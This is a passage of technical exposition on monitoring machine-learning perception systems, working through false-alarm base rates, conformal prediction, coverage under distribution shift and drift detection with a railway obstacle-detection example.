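Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and flags only 5% of familiar ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.99, better than any result on a new collection in the table. But if only 1 picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the share of alarms that are right is

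$$\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.999}\approx1.9\%$$

In 100,000 pictures, the detector raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to flag at most about 1 in 1,000 familiar pictures. The York review recommends that developers state the false alarm rate they require at a given detection rate. They also need to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs are, because a larger share of the same detector's alarms is real when such inputs are more common. If the first snow makes 1 picture in 10 unfamiliar, 68% of its alarms are real.

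The review warns against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". An alarm may correctly flag a new advertising hoarding beside the track as unfamiliar, even though the hoarding is harmless. The network may also miss an ordinary pedestrian, even though nothing about the input is unfamiliar.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the hazards of a self-parking car and derives a list of measurable conditions, such as light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and fog as visibility in metres. During use, a probability model combines these measurements with evidence about the data and the network to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly. A visibility sensor can detect fog even if the training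 set contains no foggy pictures, but it would not react to an unfamiliar object such as an ostrich.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the list contains the right answer. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues describe the standard procedure in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026). For the railway camera, it could go as follows.

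1. Fix the trained model and choose a score for how badly an answer fits a picture, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
2. Take 999 labelled pictures that played no part in training, called calibration cases, and compute the score of each one's correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerable error level $\alpha$, here 1%, and sort the $n=999$ scores from lowest to highest. The limit is the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil=\lceil0.99\times1{,}000\rceil=990$.
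4. For each new picture, list every answer whose score does not exceed the limit.

The list might contain "clear", "obstacle", both or neither, and the train would drive on only if it contained "clear" alone. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the list contains the correct answer})\ge 1-\alpha=99\%$$

This follows from ranking the new picture's score for its correct answer among the other 999. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, it falls within the limit in 990 of them. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good, although a bad model produces longer lists.

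The method needs the 1,000 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves the probability of the whole collection unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but 999 pictures from July followed by one from January are not. The method therefore assumes that the new picture is like the calibration cases, which is what a detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to check.

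The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets the railway might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the error rate for a single set of independent cases. With 999 cases, the error rate in use has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. An error level of 1 in 10,000, the SIL 4 limit per demand, requires at least 9,999 cases. With exactly 9,999, the limit on the score is the highest score in the set, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000, consistent with the rule of three.

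A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers all pictures together. Lists that are always right for 99% of pictures and always wrong for the other 1% satisfy it:

$$0.99\times100\%+0.01\times0\%=99\%$$

If 1 picture in 1,000 shows an obstacle, the 999 calibration cases will probably include at most two. If the network gives every obstacle a probability near zero, those cases have the highest scores, above position 990, so they don't affect the limit. The lists for pictures of obstacles then never include "obstacle", and the train hits every obstacle even though the guarantee holds.

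Developers can calibrate separately for obstacles, or for any other group they can name. At a 1% error level, each group needs at least 99 calibration cases. Separate calibration would protect wheelchair users at a level crossing if the developers thought of them, but developers can't collect calibration cases for a kind of object that nobody has anticipated.

### Guarantees for changed conditions

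*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested what happens without exchangeability by comparing 12 methods that predict a range instead of a single number, on seven engineering datasets. The ranges were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. The hardest tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and the remaining life of jet engines with a new type of fault.

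When the test cases resembled the training data, the conformal methods' prediction sets contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every data set. In the hardest tests, the 11 methods that always give an answer averaged between 40% and 75%, and none was consistently better than the others. Tuning on the original data helped under milder shifts but not in these tests.

The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, and abstains when too few do. Its ranges contained the true value in close to 95% of the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of the hardest ones. Abstaining is reasonable when there is too little relevant data, but a train that relied on this method would be unable to run for most of the winter. The method also gave ranges for a few old concrete samples, and was wrong on a third of them.

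Researchers have proposed several replacements for exchangeability, each with its own condition.

| Approach | What developers need from the new conditions | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the calibration cases | Unlabelled inputs | The right answer for a given input is unchanged, and old and new inputs overlap |
| Calibrate on the model's own provisional labels | Unlabelled inputs | The appearance of each class changes only to a limited extent |
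| Train a second model to predict the first one's errors | A small labelled sample | The sample is exchangeable with later cases |
| Allow for the worst shift of a given size | An upper limit on the shift | The real shift stays below that limit |

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) takes the second approach, which makes the lists of answers longer. The third comes from Zhou and colleagues. Its assumption is the easiest to defend because the developers don't have to describe the shift, but somebody has to label new cases, which is slow and expensive.

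*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that, under the last approach, the guarantee weakens by at most $\rho$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If 5% of winter pictures show snow and no calibration picture could have shown it, $\rho$ is at least 5%, and a guarantee of 99% falls to 94% at best. To preserve a guarantee near the SIL 4 limit in this way, the railway would have to show that the distribution had hardly changed.

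Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers controllers that base their safety margins on past prediction errors. Changing the margins changes how the controllers act, which may change their later errors. A guarantee based on the earlier errors may then fail, so the paper adds an allowance for this effect.

### Gradual drift and late answers

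A detector that is nearly useless for single pictures can still reveal a change across thousands of them. If a fleet records 10,000 independent pictures a day and 1 in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the 95% detector again raises many alarms, about 509 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 22. Operators could plot the daily count on a control chart, a tool long used in factories, and investigate when it exceeds about 575, which is three standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would push the count over this limit roughly once in two years. If the share of unfamiliar pictures rises to 1%, the average becomes 590, and the count will probably exceed the limit within a day or two. Pictures from one day are seldom independent, so a real chart would need wider limits.

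A lens that slowly clouds over might add only 20 alarms a day, too few to stand out in a single day's count. Averaging the counts over 30 days reduces the standard deviation to about 4, which makes 20 extra alarms a day obvious, but by then the lens has been cloudy for weeks. The York review therefore recommends monitoring over several time spans, since a lighting failure in a warehouse is sudden while the crops around a farm robot change over a season. Adelard adds that developers must choose before release between narrowly focused training data, which may give better accuracy at first, and more varied data, which may cope better with drift.

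Charts of the inputs can't reveal a concept shift, such as the new rule about plastic sheeting. To detect one, the operator has to compare the algorithm's outputs with what turned out to be true. Suppose railway staff check 200 recorded obstacles a week, and the detector's miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The expected number of misses rises from two a week to four, which in any one week could easily be chance. After five weeks, the staff would expect 20 misses instead of 10, an increase of just over three standard deviations. Labelling the pictures would add to the delay.

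In medicine the wait can be much longer. If a hospital uses a model to predict one-year survival and introduces a new treatment in January, it won't have the first complete outcomes under that treatment until the following January. At 100 patients a week, the model will have scored 5,200 people by then. Builders face a similar delay when they use early tests to predict a concrete mix's long-term strength and approve the mix on that basis, because the concrete is already part of a building by the time they can measure that strength.
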